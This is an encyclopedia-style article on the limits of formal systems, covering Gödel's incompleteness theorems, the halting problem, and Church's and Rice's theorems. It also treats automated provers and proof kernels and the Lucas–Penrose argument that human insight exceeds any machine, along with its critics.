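# Limits of formal systems for automated reasoning and the role of human oversight in man-machine systems

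## Formal systems, mechanical proof and the theorems that limit them

Automated reasoning is the use of computers to derive conclusions under rules exact enough that no step requires human judgment. The field grew out of mathematical logic and is subject to limits proved there in the 1930s. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of mechanical rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that for some classes of yes-or-no questions, no single program answers every case correctly.

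A man-machine system, now called a human-machine system, depends on both a person and a computer for its results. Philosophers and engineers have long disputed whether the theorems limiting formal systems are relevant to the person's role. Some hold that a reasoning machine will always need somebody to revise its rules and supply judgement that no rule states in advance. Critics answer that the limits apply equally to people. Others think that computers need people for reasons unrelated to Gödel or Turing, such as the need to decide what a program is for. Much of the argument depends on the theorems' assumptions, which informal accounts tend to omit.

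### Formal systems and the checking of proofs

A formal system consists of a language, a set of axioms and a set of rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that an algorithm be able to tell whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step is a legitimate use of a rule. An algorithm can therefore also tell whether any finite sequence of formulas is a proof.

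The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a system for the natural numbers. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Batzoglou, 2021) presents it with a symbol 0, a symbol S for the successor, or next number, and signs for addition, multiplication and equality. Two axioms, x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), define addition. A template for induction generates infinitely many more axioms, one for each formula. One rule, modus ponens, derives B from A and "if A then B". In this language "1 + 1 = 2" becomes S0 + S0 = SS0, and Batzoglou proves it in seven lines. One addition axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), and the other gives S0 + 0 = S0. An axiom about successors turns the second equation into S(S0 + 0) = SS0, and the transitivity of equality then gives S0 + S0 = SS0. Checking this proof requires no understanding of what a number is, because each line either matches an axiom or follows from earlier lines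 by a rule. A program can check it by comparing strings of symbols.

A program can search for proofs by generating every finite text in order of length and checking each one, and it will eventually list every theorem of the system. If a statement has no proof, the search may run forever, and the lack of a result so far never shows that no proof exists. Logicians call a set decidable when a program can answer yes or no for every candidate, and semi-decidable when a program can list the members but may never reject a non-member. The theorems of any formal system form a semi-decidable set, but for the systems that interest mathematicians, the set is usually not decidable.

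Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, briefly considered including a person in this search. He described "choice machines", which halt at certain points until "some arbitrary choice has been made by an external operator". He thought them the natural device for axiomatic systems, where several rules may apply at each step. In a footnote he then showed that an automatic machine can replace the operator. If every choice is between 0 and 1, a finite string of choices determines each proof. Each string corresponds to a number, so an automatic machine can carry out proof 1, proof 2, proof 3 and so on. A skilled operator can therefore shorten the search enormously but cannot add to the theorems the system can prove.

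### Provers, proof assistants and kernels

Exhaustive search is infeasible in practice, so an automated prover, a program that looks for proofs without step-by-step direction, uses heuristics to avoid most dead ends. Malaby, Dragun and Licato (2020) illustrate the difficulty in *Towards Concise, Machine-discovered Proofs of Gödel's Two Incompleteness Theorems*. Their framework, MATR, relied on resolution, a procedure that adds the negation of the goal to the premises and derives consequences until a contradiction appears. They ran it under time and memory limits and supplied intermediate statements themselves to keep the search from growing too large. Even so, when they added one general principle about provability as an axiom, a subproof that had needed 97 clauses failed to finish within 2,000. They recast the principle as a special rule, and MATR then completed the proof in four rounds.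 The result was shorter than the sketch they had started from. These figures do not indicate how current provers perform, but they show how sharply the effort a search takes can depend on how people set up the problem.

With a proof assistant, a person or a program writes the proof in a formal language, and the computer checks it. *Foundations* (Avigad, 2020) describes the layers of such software. A parser converts what the user types into an internal form. An elaborator fills in what the user left implicit. For example, it infers that x + y means integer addition when x and y are integers. The kernel, a small program, checks the result against the rules of the system. An error in a search heuristic does little harm, since the kernel will reject a bad proof. An error in the elaborator can do more harm, because the kernel may then certify a valid proof of a statement the user did not intend.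 Some assistants export their proofs so that independent programs can recheck them, and several projects have verified kernels themselves, sometimes down to the machine code.

The kernel establishes that a text is a proof in a given system, but not that the system itself yields correct results. Avigad calls this second question "a matter of theology as much as science", since mathematicians rely on intuition, training and respect for the history of their subject to answer it. Gödel's results partly explain why software cannot take over this judgement.

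### The two incompleteness theorems

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, complete if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language, and sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness implies consistency, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false statements. *Incompleteness Ex Machina* (Oberhoff, 2019) compares a consistent but unsound system to a government that denies a fire at one of its nuclear reactors. The denials are false, but the government does not contradict itself until it confesses.

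The first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, applies to any consistent formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic, which consists of seven axioms about successor, addition and multiplication, without induction. Every such system is incomplete, meaning that its language contains a statement that the system neither proves nor refutes. Logicians call such a statement independent of the system. The theorem also applies to systems about things other than numbers if one can translate Robinson arithmetic into them. It therefore applies to ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, even though these axioms suffice for all ordinary mathematics. Adding the independent statement as an axiom does not make a system complete, because the enlarged system satisfies the same hypotheses and has an independent statement of its own.

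The second incompleteness theorem requires a system with slightly more arithmetic than the first does, including a limited form of induction. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel announced the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930. John von Neumann was in the audience, and on 20 November he wrote to Gödel that he had found the second theorem as a corollary.

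Every hypothesis of the first incompleteness theorem is necessary. A theory that took all the truths of arithmetic as axioms would be consistent and complete, but no program could recognise its axioms, so it would not be a formal system. An inconsistent system is complete only because it proves every statement. Some theories too weak to meet the theorem's arithmetic requirement are both consistent and complete.

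### The first theorem from the halting problem

Gödel's original proof involves a long construction in number theory. A shorter proof, which *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) calls the computer scientist's proof, uses the theory of programs. It starts from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop.

No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual argument. If such a program H existed, one could write a program q that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H returns yes, q enters an endless loop; if H returns no, q stops at once. When run on its own text, q then halts if and only if it does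 not halt, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. Watching a program run can show that it halts but not that it never will, because a program that has run for a year may still stop later.

Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu accept the credit only with a qualification. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and the word "halt" does not occur in the paper. He proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine prints infinitely many digits, or whether it ever prints a particular symbol. The printing question is essentially the halting problem, since one can make a program print a special symbol just before it stops. Stephen Kleene published the now familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

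To derive incompleteness, suppose that a sound formal system F contains Robinson arithmetic and proves or refutes every statement of the form "program p halts on its own text".

1. Given a program p, write down two statements in the language of F: that p halts on its own text, and that it does not.
2. Go through all finite texts in order of length, and check whether each is a proof in F of one statement or the other.
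3. By supposition F proves one of the two, so the search comes to an end.
4. Because F is sound, the statement it proves is true.
5. The search therefore decides, for every p, whether p halts on its own text. No program can do this, so F must leave at least one such statement unsettled.

If p did halt, its run would be finite, and Robinson arithmetic could verify it step by step. So whenever F proves neither that p halts nor that it never halts, p in fact never halts, and F fails to prove a true statement.

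Step 4 relies on the strong assumption that F is sound. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a variant that shows what follows from consistency alone. It runs p while searching only for a proof that p does not halt. If F is consistent, any such proof must be correct, because if p halted, F would prove that it halts and could not also prove that it does not. Every consistent F therefore fails to prove some true statement that a program never halts. However, consistency alone does not prevent F from settling the question wrongly, by proving the false statement that the program halts.

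J. Barkley Rosser closed this gap in 1936. In Oberhoff's version of Rosser's device, a program B takes the text of a program A and searches through all possible proofs in F. If B finds a proof that A does not halt on its own text, B stops. If it finds a proof that A does halt, B enters an endless loop. Suppose B runs on its own text. If F proved that this run never halts, B would find the proof and stop, and F could verify that finite computation and so also prove that the run halts. If F proved that the run halts, B would find that proof and enter the endless loop, which F could also verify. Either proof would make F inconsistent, so a consistent F proves neither.

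### How the Gödel sentence is built

The argument from halting shows that independent statements exist. Gödel's method constructs one mechanically from a description of the system, and his second incompleteness theorem depends on the details of that construction.

Gödel began by giving a number to every symbol, formula and sequence of formulas. Batzoglou explains that he used the Chinese remainder theorem to pack a list of numbers into one. For any list, we can choose divisors with no common factors and find a single number whose remainders are the entries of the list. Statements about formulas and proofs then become statements about numbers. Because checking a proof is mechanical, there is an arithmetical formula Proof(x, y) that is true exactly when x is the number of a proof in F of the formula with number y. For any two particular numbers, F can prove or refute that this relation holds.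 The formula Prov(y), defined as "there is an x such that Proof(x, y)", means that the formula with number y is provable.

The next step makes a sentence refer, in effect, to its own number. If a formula with a blank in it has number n, let d(n) be the number of the sentence formed by putting n into the blank. This operation is mechanical, so arithmetic can express it. Let k be the number of the formula "not Prov(d(x))", where x marks the blank. Putting k into the blank gives the sentence G, "not Prov(d(k))", and d(k) is the number of G itself. If g stands for that number, F proves that G holds if and only if Prov(g) does not. G is the Gödel sentence of F, and people often gloss it as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution with this gloss because the construction guarantees only that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value, not the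 same meaning.

Suppose that F proved G. The proof would have a number, and F could verify that this number codes a proof of G, so F would prove Prov(g). By the equivalence, F would also prove the negation of G and so be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true, because by the equivalence G is true exactly when F does not prove it.

The other half of the argument, that F cannot prove the negation of G, requires more than consistency. If F proved the negation, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each particular number that it does not. These results do not formally contradict each other, but the claim that such a number exists is false. Gödel ruled this case out with a special assumption stronger than consistency. It is enough to assume that F proves no false statement of the form "there is a number such that", where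 a program can check the condition for each number. Soundness implies this and much more, and Rosser's device makes the extra assumption unnecessary.

For the second theorem, let Con be the arithmetical statement that F does not prove 0 = 1. Con expresses the consistency of F, since an inconsistent system proves everything. The argument that a consistent F does not prove G used only elementary reasoning about finite texts, which can be carried out in F. So F proves "if Con, then G". If F also proved Con, it would prove G by modus ponens. But a consistent F does not prove G, so it does not prove Con.

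Proving in detail that F can carry out such reasoning itself was difficult, and David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof only in 1939. The second theorem, unlike the first, also depends on how provability is expressed. Suppose a proof counts as valid only when no proof of the opposite statement has a smaller number. If F is consistent, this definition gives exactly the same theorems as before, but F can then prove its own "consistency" because the new definition guarantees it. The theorem therefore requires a formula that expresses provability in the ordinary sense.

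It also applies only to proofs within F. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic is consistent. His proof is ordinary mathematics and uses induction along an ordering longer than that of the natural numbers. One can also add Con to F as an axiom, but the larger system will not prove its own consistency either.

### Church's theorem, Rice's theorem and oracle machines

The halting problem also limits pure logic. A formula of first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", is valid if it is true under every interpretation of its other symbols. Every valid formula has a proof from a standard set of rules, so a program can list all the valid formulas. Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which was to find a procedure for deciding whether any given formula is valid. Church's theorem states that no such procedure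 exists.

The proof is short given the other results. Robinson arithmetic has only seven axioms, which can be joined into a single sentence A. A statement B follows from Robinson arithmetic exactly when "if A then B" is valid. A program that decided validity would therefore decide what Robinson arithmetic proves. Since Robinson arithmetic proves every true statement that a particular program halts, this would also decide the halting problem. Turing independently reached the same conclusion by constructing, for each of his machines, a formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0.

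Turing carefully distinguished his result from Gödel's. He observed that if, for every formula, either it or its negation were provable, a machine listing the provable formulas would eventually reach one of the two, which would solve the decision problem. Completeness would therefore imply decidability, but some incomplete theories are also decidable.

H. G. Rice proved in 1953 that the difficulty extends far beyond halting. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs, as opposed to its text. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. For the proof, we can assume that some program A has the property and that a program which never produces any output lacks it. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument applies to the property's absence.) Given a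 program p and an input x, we can write a new program that runs p on x, discards the result, and then behaves exactly as A does. If p halts on x, the new program computes what A computes and has the property. If p does not halt, the new program computes nothing and lacks it. A test for the property would therefore be a test for halting. The theorem covers whether a program ever outputs a 7, whether it computes the same function as another program, and whether an AI system's outputs meet some condition on every possible input. It does not cover a program's length or whether it stops within a thousand steps, which we can find out by counting or by running it.

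Turing introduced oracle machines in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), which Copeland reprints in *The Essential Turing*. An oracle machine is a program that may put questions to an outside source and use the answers without computing them. The definition does not specify what the source is or how it works. If the oracle correctly answers every halting question about ordinary programs, an oracle machine can decide the ordinary halting problem. But the argument about the program q applies almost word for word to programs that use this oracle, so no machine with that oracle can decide which of them halt.

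Hamkins and Nenu discuss a question that shows a limit of such an oracle. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and nobody knows whether there are infinitely many. A program could search for these pairs and print one digit for each pair it finds. A halting oracle could determine whether the program will print another digit after any given moment. For programs in general, however, even a machine with a halting oracle cannot decide whether the digits go on forever. The person in a man-machine system is not an oracle in this sense, because a mathematical oracle by definition never makes a mistake and answers every question in its class.

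### What the theorems leave open

A statement is independent only relative to a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a common misunderstanding that the first incompleteness theorem shows some truths cannot be proved at all. Any statement that one system fails to prove can be proved in another, even if only by adding it as an axiom, and often the stronger system is better justified than that. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that certain sequences of natural numbers always reach 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. Their result does not cast doubt on Goodstein's theorem, because his proof uses accepted methods that Peano arithmetic lacks.

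The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it is independent of ZFC. This case is harder because mathematicians have no agreed reason to call the statement true or false, and some doubt that it has a truth value.

The theorems do not apply to some useful theories. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the arithmetic of natural numbers with addition but without multiplication is complete and decidable. Alfred Tarski did the same, in work published in 1948, for elementary Euclidean geometry and for the algebra of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication. A program can therefore decide whether any polynomial equation has real solutions. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970, completing work by Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no program can do so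 in general for whole-number solutions. The two questions can have different answers, since x² + y² = 3 has infinitely many real solutions but no whole-number ones. The real numbers are easier to handle because the language of real algebra cannot single out the whole numbers, and so cannot express the undecidable problems about them.

Individual questions in an undecidable class may still be easy. Turing remarked that although no general process identifies the machines that print digits forever, one can often prove that particular classes of machine do so. He also considered the infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that records whether each machine in turn prints digits forever. As far as anyone knew, he wrote, it might be possible to calculate any assigned number of figures of this sequence, but not by a uniform process. After enough figures, "an essentially new method is necessary in order to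 obtain more". He did not say in that paper where the new methods would come from, or whether a machine could find them.

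## The view that human insight exceeds any fixed set of rules

No program can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods. From this, the American logician Emil Post concluded in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944) that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative".

He also used the word "creative" in a technical sense, for certain semi-decidable sets. The programs that halt on their own text form such a set. Suppose that a program L lists only programs that never halt on their own text. We can use the same self-reference that proves the halting problem undecidable to write another program that runs forever on its own text but that L never lists. Anyone who trusts L can always extend its list in this way. However, the recipe for writing the new program is mechanical, so a program could follow it as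 well as a person could, though the recipe doesn't provide a reason to trust L.

Ernest Nagel and James R. Newman brought a similar idea to a wide audience in their book *Gödel's Proof* (1958). The calculating machines of their day followed a fixed set of directives step by step. These directives correspond to a formal system's rules of inference, so each machine must fail on countless problems in elementary number theory, however fast it runs. Engineers might build a machine for any one problem, but no single machine could solve them all. Nagel and Newman allowed that the brain may have limits of its own, and they described it as embodying rules of operation, though far more powerful ones than any machine then had. They concluded only that robots had no immediate prospect of replacing the human mind. A mechanist, someone who thinks that a Turing machine could reproduce human reasoning, could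 accept all this. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, traces the first generation of Gödelian arguments to Nagel and Newman's 1956 article and notes that Gödel was unhappy with their reasoning.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that Gödel's theorem proves mechanism false, and he applied this claim to every possible machine.

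1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions. We can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, so whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of a formal system.
2. A machine that models the mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, because minds can, and it must be consistent, because minds are, apart from their mistakes.
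3. By the first incompleteness theorem, the machine's formal system does not prove its own Gödel sentence. The machine therefore cannot produce that sentence as true.
4. A person standing outside the system can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
6. The same reasoning applies to any machine, so mechanism is false.

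A mechanist might object to premise 1 on the grounds that the brain is partly random. Lucas therefore considered what a machine can do rather than what it must do, and allowed it to make random choices, for example by counting the radium atoms that decay in half a minute. The machine may choose only among steps that its rules permit, so it may pick which theorem to prove next but may not "prove" a falsehood. Everything it can prove is therefore still a theorem of one system.

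Critics have mostly attacked premise 4, because the person can see that the sentence is true only by knowing that the machine is consistent. Premise 2 is also open to doubt. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem would not apply. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert any statement. He also considered an inconsistent machine that discards the longer of two conflicting proofs. Such a machine would accept a rule of inference in one case and reject it in another merely to avoid a contradiction, and he thought this too irrational to be a model of the mind.

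### The contest between mechanist and mathematician

Lucas compared the dispute to a game. The mechanist moves first by naming a definite machine as a model of the mind. Lucas answers with the machine's Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot prove but he can see to be true. The mechanist may then modify the machine, for instance by adding the sentence as an axiom, but the new machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. To win, the mechanist must name a machine in which Lucas can find no fault, which Lucas held to be impossible in principle.

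Turing objected in 1950 that a person who outdoes one machine scores only a petty triumph, and never triumphs over all machines at once. Lucas agreed but thought this irrelevant, because the mechanist claims that some single machine can do everything a mind can do. To refute that claim, Lucas needs to find something a mind can do that the machine cannot, for whichever machine the mechanist names, and it can be a different thing for each machine. Similarly, for every natural number there is a greater one, although no number is greater than every number.

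The mechanist might also try to automate Lucas's method. Constructing a Gödel sentence is a standard procedure, so a machine could construct one, add it to its axioms, and repeat without end. A machine with such a component, which Lucas called a "Gödelizing operator", would accept an infinite series of Gödel sentences. But a finite rule generates the series, so the machine still corresponds to a formal system, which has a Gödel sentence outside the series. Lucas concluded that the mind "always has the last word". The statistician I. J. Good answered that people, too, eventually run out of ways to describe the next system.

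Another suggestion, from the logician Hartley Rogers, was that a machine might provisionally adopt unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas pointed out that a machine which adopted whichever of two opposite statements it met first might accept the negation of its own Gödel sentence, which would make it unsound, though still consistent. If definite rules guided its choices instead, Gödel's method would apply to the machine with those rules included.

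Lucas traced the difference between minds and machines to self-consciousness. A machine can take account of its own performance only by acquiring a new part, which makes it a different machine, whereas a mind can reflect on itself and remain the same mind. He admitted that here the thesis becomes "more a matter of conceptual analysis than mathematical discovery". He also accepted that a sufficiently complex artefact might answer its Gödel question correctly, but said that its builders would then have created a mind. It would no longer count as a machine, because nobody could work out the limits of its behaviour from its parts and their initial state. Even if his argument succeeds, it excludes only artificial mathematicians that are Turing machines, a class that includes every ordinary computer program.

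### Penrose's first argument

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and applied it to the methods that mathematicians share. Mathematicians can convince one another, so if they rely on an algorithm, it must in effect be the same one for all of them. If they knew this algorithm and could see that it was sound, they could also see the truth of its Gödel sentence, which the algorithm cannot establish. The algorithm would therefore have to be so obscure that nobody could tell whether it was valid. Penrose found this absurd because a mathematical proof reduces an argument to simple and obvious steps, and nobody has to accept rules they cannot understand.

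In a reply to critics, Penrose (1996) recalled that a logic course at Cambridge in 1952–53 had turned him away from a computational view of the mind. He took Gödel to have shown how to go beyond any trustworthy system of rules. His first conclusion was that mathematicians do not find truth by using an algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepted this but saw no threat to artificial intelligence, since people might still rely on a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

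Penrose thought such an algorithm very unlikely to exist. He argued that it would have to settle questions that go beyond the usual axioms of set theory, but such questions did not affect our ancestors' survival, so natural selection could hardly have produced it. He thought selection had instead favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he added that people would recognise the algorithm as sound if they saw it, because they would find each of its axioms true and each of its rules valid.

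Chalmers objected that a simulation of a brain need not resemble a set of axioms and rules. A theorem of logic guarantees that some formal system gives the same results, but its rules might be as complicated as the simulation, and inspecting them might not reveal whether they are valid. The objection is strong, and it applies equally to Lucas's game, in which the mathematician must be able to judge whatever machine the mechanist names.

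Penrose went on to infer that consciousness arises from quantum processes and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, some critics doubt that these claims would follow even if mechanism were false.

### The second argument of *Shadows of the Mind*

The third chapter of *Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, near its end, which most reviewers missed and which Chalmers thought much more interesting. A mathematician begins by supposing "I am F", meaning that the formal system F captures every method of proof open to human beings. The argument does not require anyone to examine a formal system and find it sound.

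1. My methods of proof are sound. If I am F, then F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added as an axiom. If I am F, the added statement is true, so F′ is sound as well.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. I have just established that sentence by my own methods, with only the extra assumption that I am F.
5. F′ consists of exactly those methods and that assumption, so F′ should be able to prove the sentence too.
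6. Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other, so I am not F. Since F could have been any formal system, no formal system captures my methods.

A system extended with the claim that it is sound normally proves the Gödel sentence of the original system but not its own. Here F′ appears to prove its own, because the mathematician trusts his methods whatever system they turn out to be.

Penrose developed the argument in terms of robots that do mathematics. Learning and artificial evolution might make a robot's program too complicated for anyone to understand, but its builders would still know the procedures that produced it. Penrose argued that these procedures are enough to construct the robots' formal system, so the robots could apply the argument to themselves. He summarised the reasoning in a dialogue between a robot and its maker. The robot concludes that God must have implanted its algorithm through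 the chance elements in its design, and it goes mad.

### Objections and Penrose's reply

Chalmers thought that the contradiction was genuine but that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption for it. He adapted a proof that Daryl McCullough had suggested to him. The proof applies to any reasoner, computational or not, that can do elementary arithmetic and think about its own beliefs. It assumes that whenever the reasoner can assert a statement, the reasoner can also assert that it believes the statement. It also assumes that the reasoner knows this about itself, knows that it can reason by modus ponens, and is certain that it does not believe a contradiction.

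Gödel's construction gives a sentence G equivalent to "I do not believe G". The reasoner can argue that if it believed G, it would believe both that it believes G and that it does not, which is a contradiction. It is certain that it believes no contradiction, so it concludes that it does not believe G. This conclusion is equivalent to G, so the reasoner asserts G and therefore believes it. It now believes the contradiction it was certain of avoiding.

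This proof does not assume that the reasoner is a formal system. People with non-computational insight would reach the same contradiction if they were certain of their own consistency, so the contradiction cannot show that people are not machines. Chalmers concluded that people may be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

In *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, McCullough (1995) illustrated the point with a thought experiment. An experimenter attaches probes to a subject's brain that light a lamp marked "yes" or "no" according to what the subject believes. The experimenter then asks whether the "no" lamp will light. If the subject believes that it will not, it lights, and the belief is false. A subject whose beliefs are all true therefore cannot believe the correct answer, "no". If he is also sure that all his beliefs are true, he will work this out, come to believe that the answer is "no",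 and be wrong. McCullough added that Penrose's reasoning would rule out any mathematical theory of the mind, including the kind of non-computable scientific theory that Penrose hopes for.

In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the Stanford logician Feferman (1995) found an ambiguity in Penrose's use of "sound" that affects the second argument, although, as Penrose complained, he did not discuss that argument. Penrose sometimes used the word in its full sense and sometimes for a system that is right whenever it proves that a computation never halts. For systems with enough arithmetic, this weaker condition is equivalent to consistency, and the argument from Gödel's theorem requires only this condition. Feferman also corrected several technical errors, including a mistake about the logical form of the special assumption in Gödel's original proof. Penrose accepted the corrections and changed later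 printings, and both thought that the errors did not in themselves undermine the main case.

Feferman's wider doubts are more instructive because he, like Penrose, found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. Mathematicians find proofs by heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, rather than by searching through every proof a system can generate. The result can be checked mechanically only afterwards. Whether a program could reach the same theorems by another route is a separate question, and Feferman thought Penrose's attempt to settle it with Gödel's theorem led into "dead-end dialectics". He also denied that accepting a system's Gödel sentence requires a grasp of a mathematical reality that the system describes. Logicians can sometimes show that a system is consistent if another system is, and they may have better reasons for trusting the other one.

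In reply to Chalmers, Penrose pointed out that his mathematician only supposes "I am F" and need not know it. If the argument works, it therefore shows that people cannot be F, not merely that they could never discover it. He then argued that trusting oneself leads to contradiction only when there is no limit on what one may assert. His argument concerned only what he called P-sentences, each of which states that a particular computation never halts, and it needed soundness only for these. An oracle machine, unlike any program, could assert all the true P-sentences and nothing else. Such a reasoner can privately believe that all its assertions are true. Chalmers's sentence G creates no contradiction, because for this reasoner G is not a P-sentence and so the reasoner may not assert it.

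The example shows that a non-computational reasoner could consistently trust itself, but not that human mathematicians are such reasoners. A mechanist can still say that mathematicians' confidence in their own methods, however reasonable, falls short of certainty, and without that certainty the argument loses its first step. Penrose warned that calling mathematical reasoning fundamentally unsound undermines the science that depends on it. But being less than certain that one's methods are sound is a much weaker position than believing them unsound, and science does not ordinarily require certainty.

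### Attempts to make the arguments precise

These arguments rely on an informal notion of what an idealised human mind could prove. Koellner stated principles for this notion exactly and examined what follows from them. His formal system combines Peano arithmetic with axioms about truth and human provability, which he chose to be favourable to Lucas and Penrose. Under these axioms, the idealised mind proves only truths, knows every valid formula of first-order logic, draws every conclusion that modus ponens allows, and knows that it has proved whatever it has proved.

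William Reinhardt had shown that, under these principles, the idealised mind does not know any particular Turing machine to be its equal. He had also shown that the principles are consistent with the mind being equal to some Turing machine. Timothy Carlson later proved that the mind may know that it is equal to one, provided that it does not know which. The principles therefore cannot establish Lucas's conclusion that the mind is not a machine. Koellner suggests that supporters of the argument may have confused the claim that I could not know that I am any particular machine with the claim that I am not a machine.

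Penrose's second argument needs a richer language because it applies the notions of truth and provability to sentences that themselves mention truth and provability. Without restrictions, this leads to paradoxes like the liar paradox, in which a speaker says that what he is saying is false. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, Shapiro argued that Penrose's premises are inconsistent if these notions are unrestricted, and that the usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or require further presuppositions.

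Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found a natural system for the argument, DTK, which avoids paradox by separating sentences that have a determinate truth value from those that do not. The argument is invalid in DTK. Koellner also showed that DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, that either the mind surpasses every machine or some mathematical truths are beyond human proof, but does not prove or refute either alternative. Adding stronger principles about human provability does not change this, and he gave reasons to expect the same result under other plausible theories of truth.

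Logicians still disagree about where Penrose's argument fails. Koellner had rejected two of its steps because they apply rules for truth and provability to indeterminate sentences. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2021) defends both steps by interpreting the sentences as statements about arithmetical formulas, but still finds the argument partly inconclusive. A later paper, *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), argues that under certain conditions what people can know must differ from what any formal system proves, but that either may go beyond the other. Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, found that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of the argument. He constructed a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but judged the resulting argument intuitively implausible.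 These results leave open whether human insight exceeds every machine, but they show that nobody has yet derived this from the incompleteness theorems without assumptions that a mechanist can reasonably reject.

### What the view would mean for automated reasoning

If Lucas and Penrose were right, people would always be needed to judge whether a reasoning machine's current rules can be trusted and to go beyond them, however much the machine improved. Suppose a prover works within a system F. A mathematician who recognises that F is sound can add its Gödel sentence as an axiom, and then do the same for the enlarged system. A machine that automated these additions would again need somebody outside it. The same would be true of a program that learns, because its learning procedure is also a program.

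Lucas and Penrose need the claim that human mathematicians can improve on every machine. The first incompleteness theorem implies only the weaker claim that every sound machine can be improved by some person or some other machine, which mechanists accept. A simple routine can write down a system's Gödel sentence, and another program with stronger axioms may be able to prove it. If only the weaker claim holds, a user whose prover cannot settle an independent statement could turn either to a mathematician or to a stronger prover.

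Even if human insight exceeds any fixed set of rules, machines could still do most of the work in mathematics. Lucas called the questions that a machine cannot answer "niggling, even trivial", and he accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect. Feferman observed that most everyday mathematics fits into relatively weak formal systems. A machine might therefore find nearly all the proofs, but mathematicians would still be needed to decide which stronger axioms to accept.

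## The view that the limits bind people and machines alike

The arguments of Lucas and Penrose depend on people being exempt from the limits that the theorems place on machines. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, pointed out that supporters of this "mathematical objection" to thinking machines had stated the exemption without proving it. A critic can therefore accept every theorem about formal systems and still question whether people are exempt.

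In a 2020 foreword to a collection of essays on the subject, Kossak reports that logicians have rejected the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. Rejecting those arguments does not prove mechanism. Some critics claim only that nobody has shown a relevant difference between people and machines, while others try to show that people have the same kind of limits.

### Machines that may make mistakes

Turing had first answered the objection on 20 February 1947, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society about a computer he was designing. Copeland describes the lecture as the earliest known public one to mention computer intelligence. The objection was that, for certain formal systems, no machine can sort the provable formulas from the unprovable ones, so a machine built for that task must sometimes give no answer. A mathematician faced with the same formula would look for new methods and ought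 eventually to reach a decision.

Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. Its designers could let it occasionally give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods, but people give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The theorems establish almost exactly that, but they do not limit how intelligent a machine can be if it is not expected to be infallible. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience.

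A simple program shows how much allowing errors can change. For every program p, it lists the statement that p never halts on its own text. It also runs all these programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and whenever one halts, it removes the statement about that program. It eventually removes every false statement and never removes a true one, so in the long run its list is correct about every program. No consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove all of these true statements. But nobody can tell in general which of the statements currently on the list will stay there.

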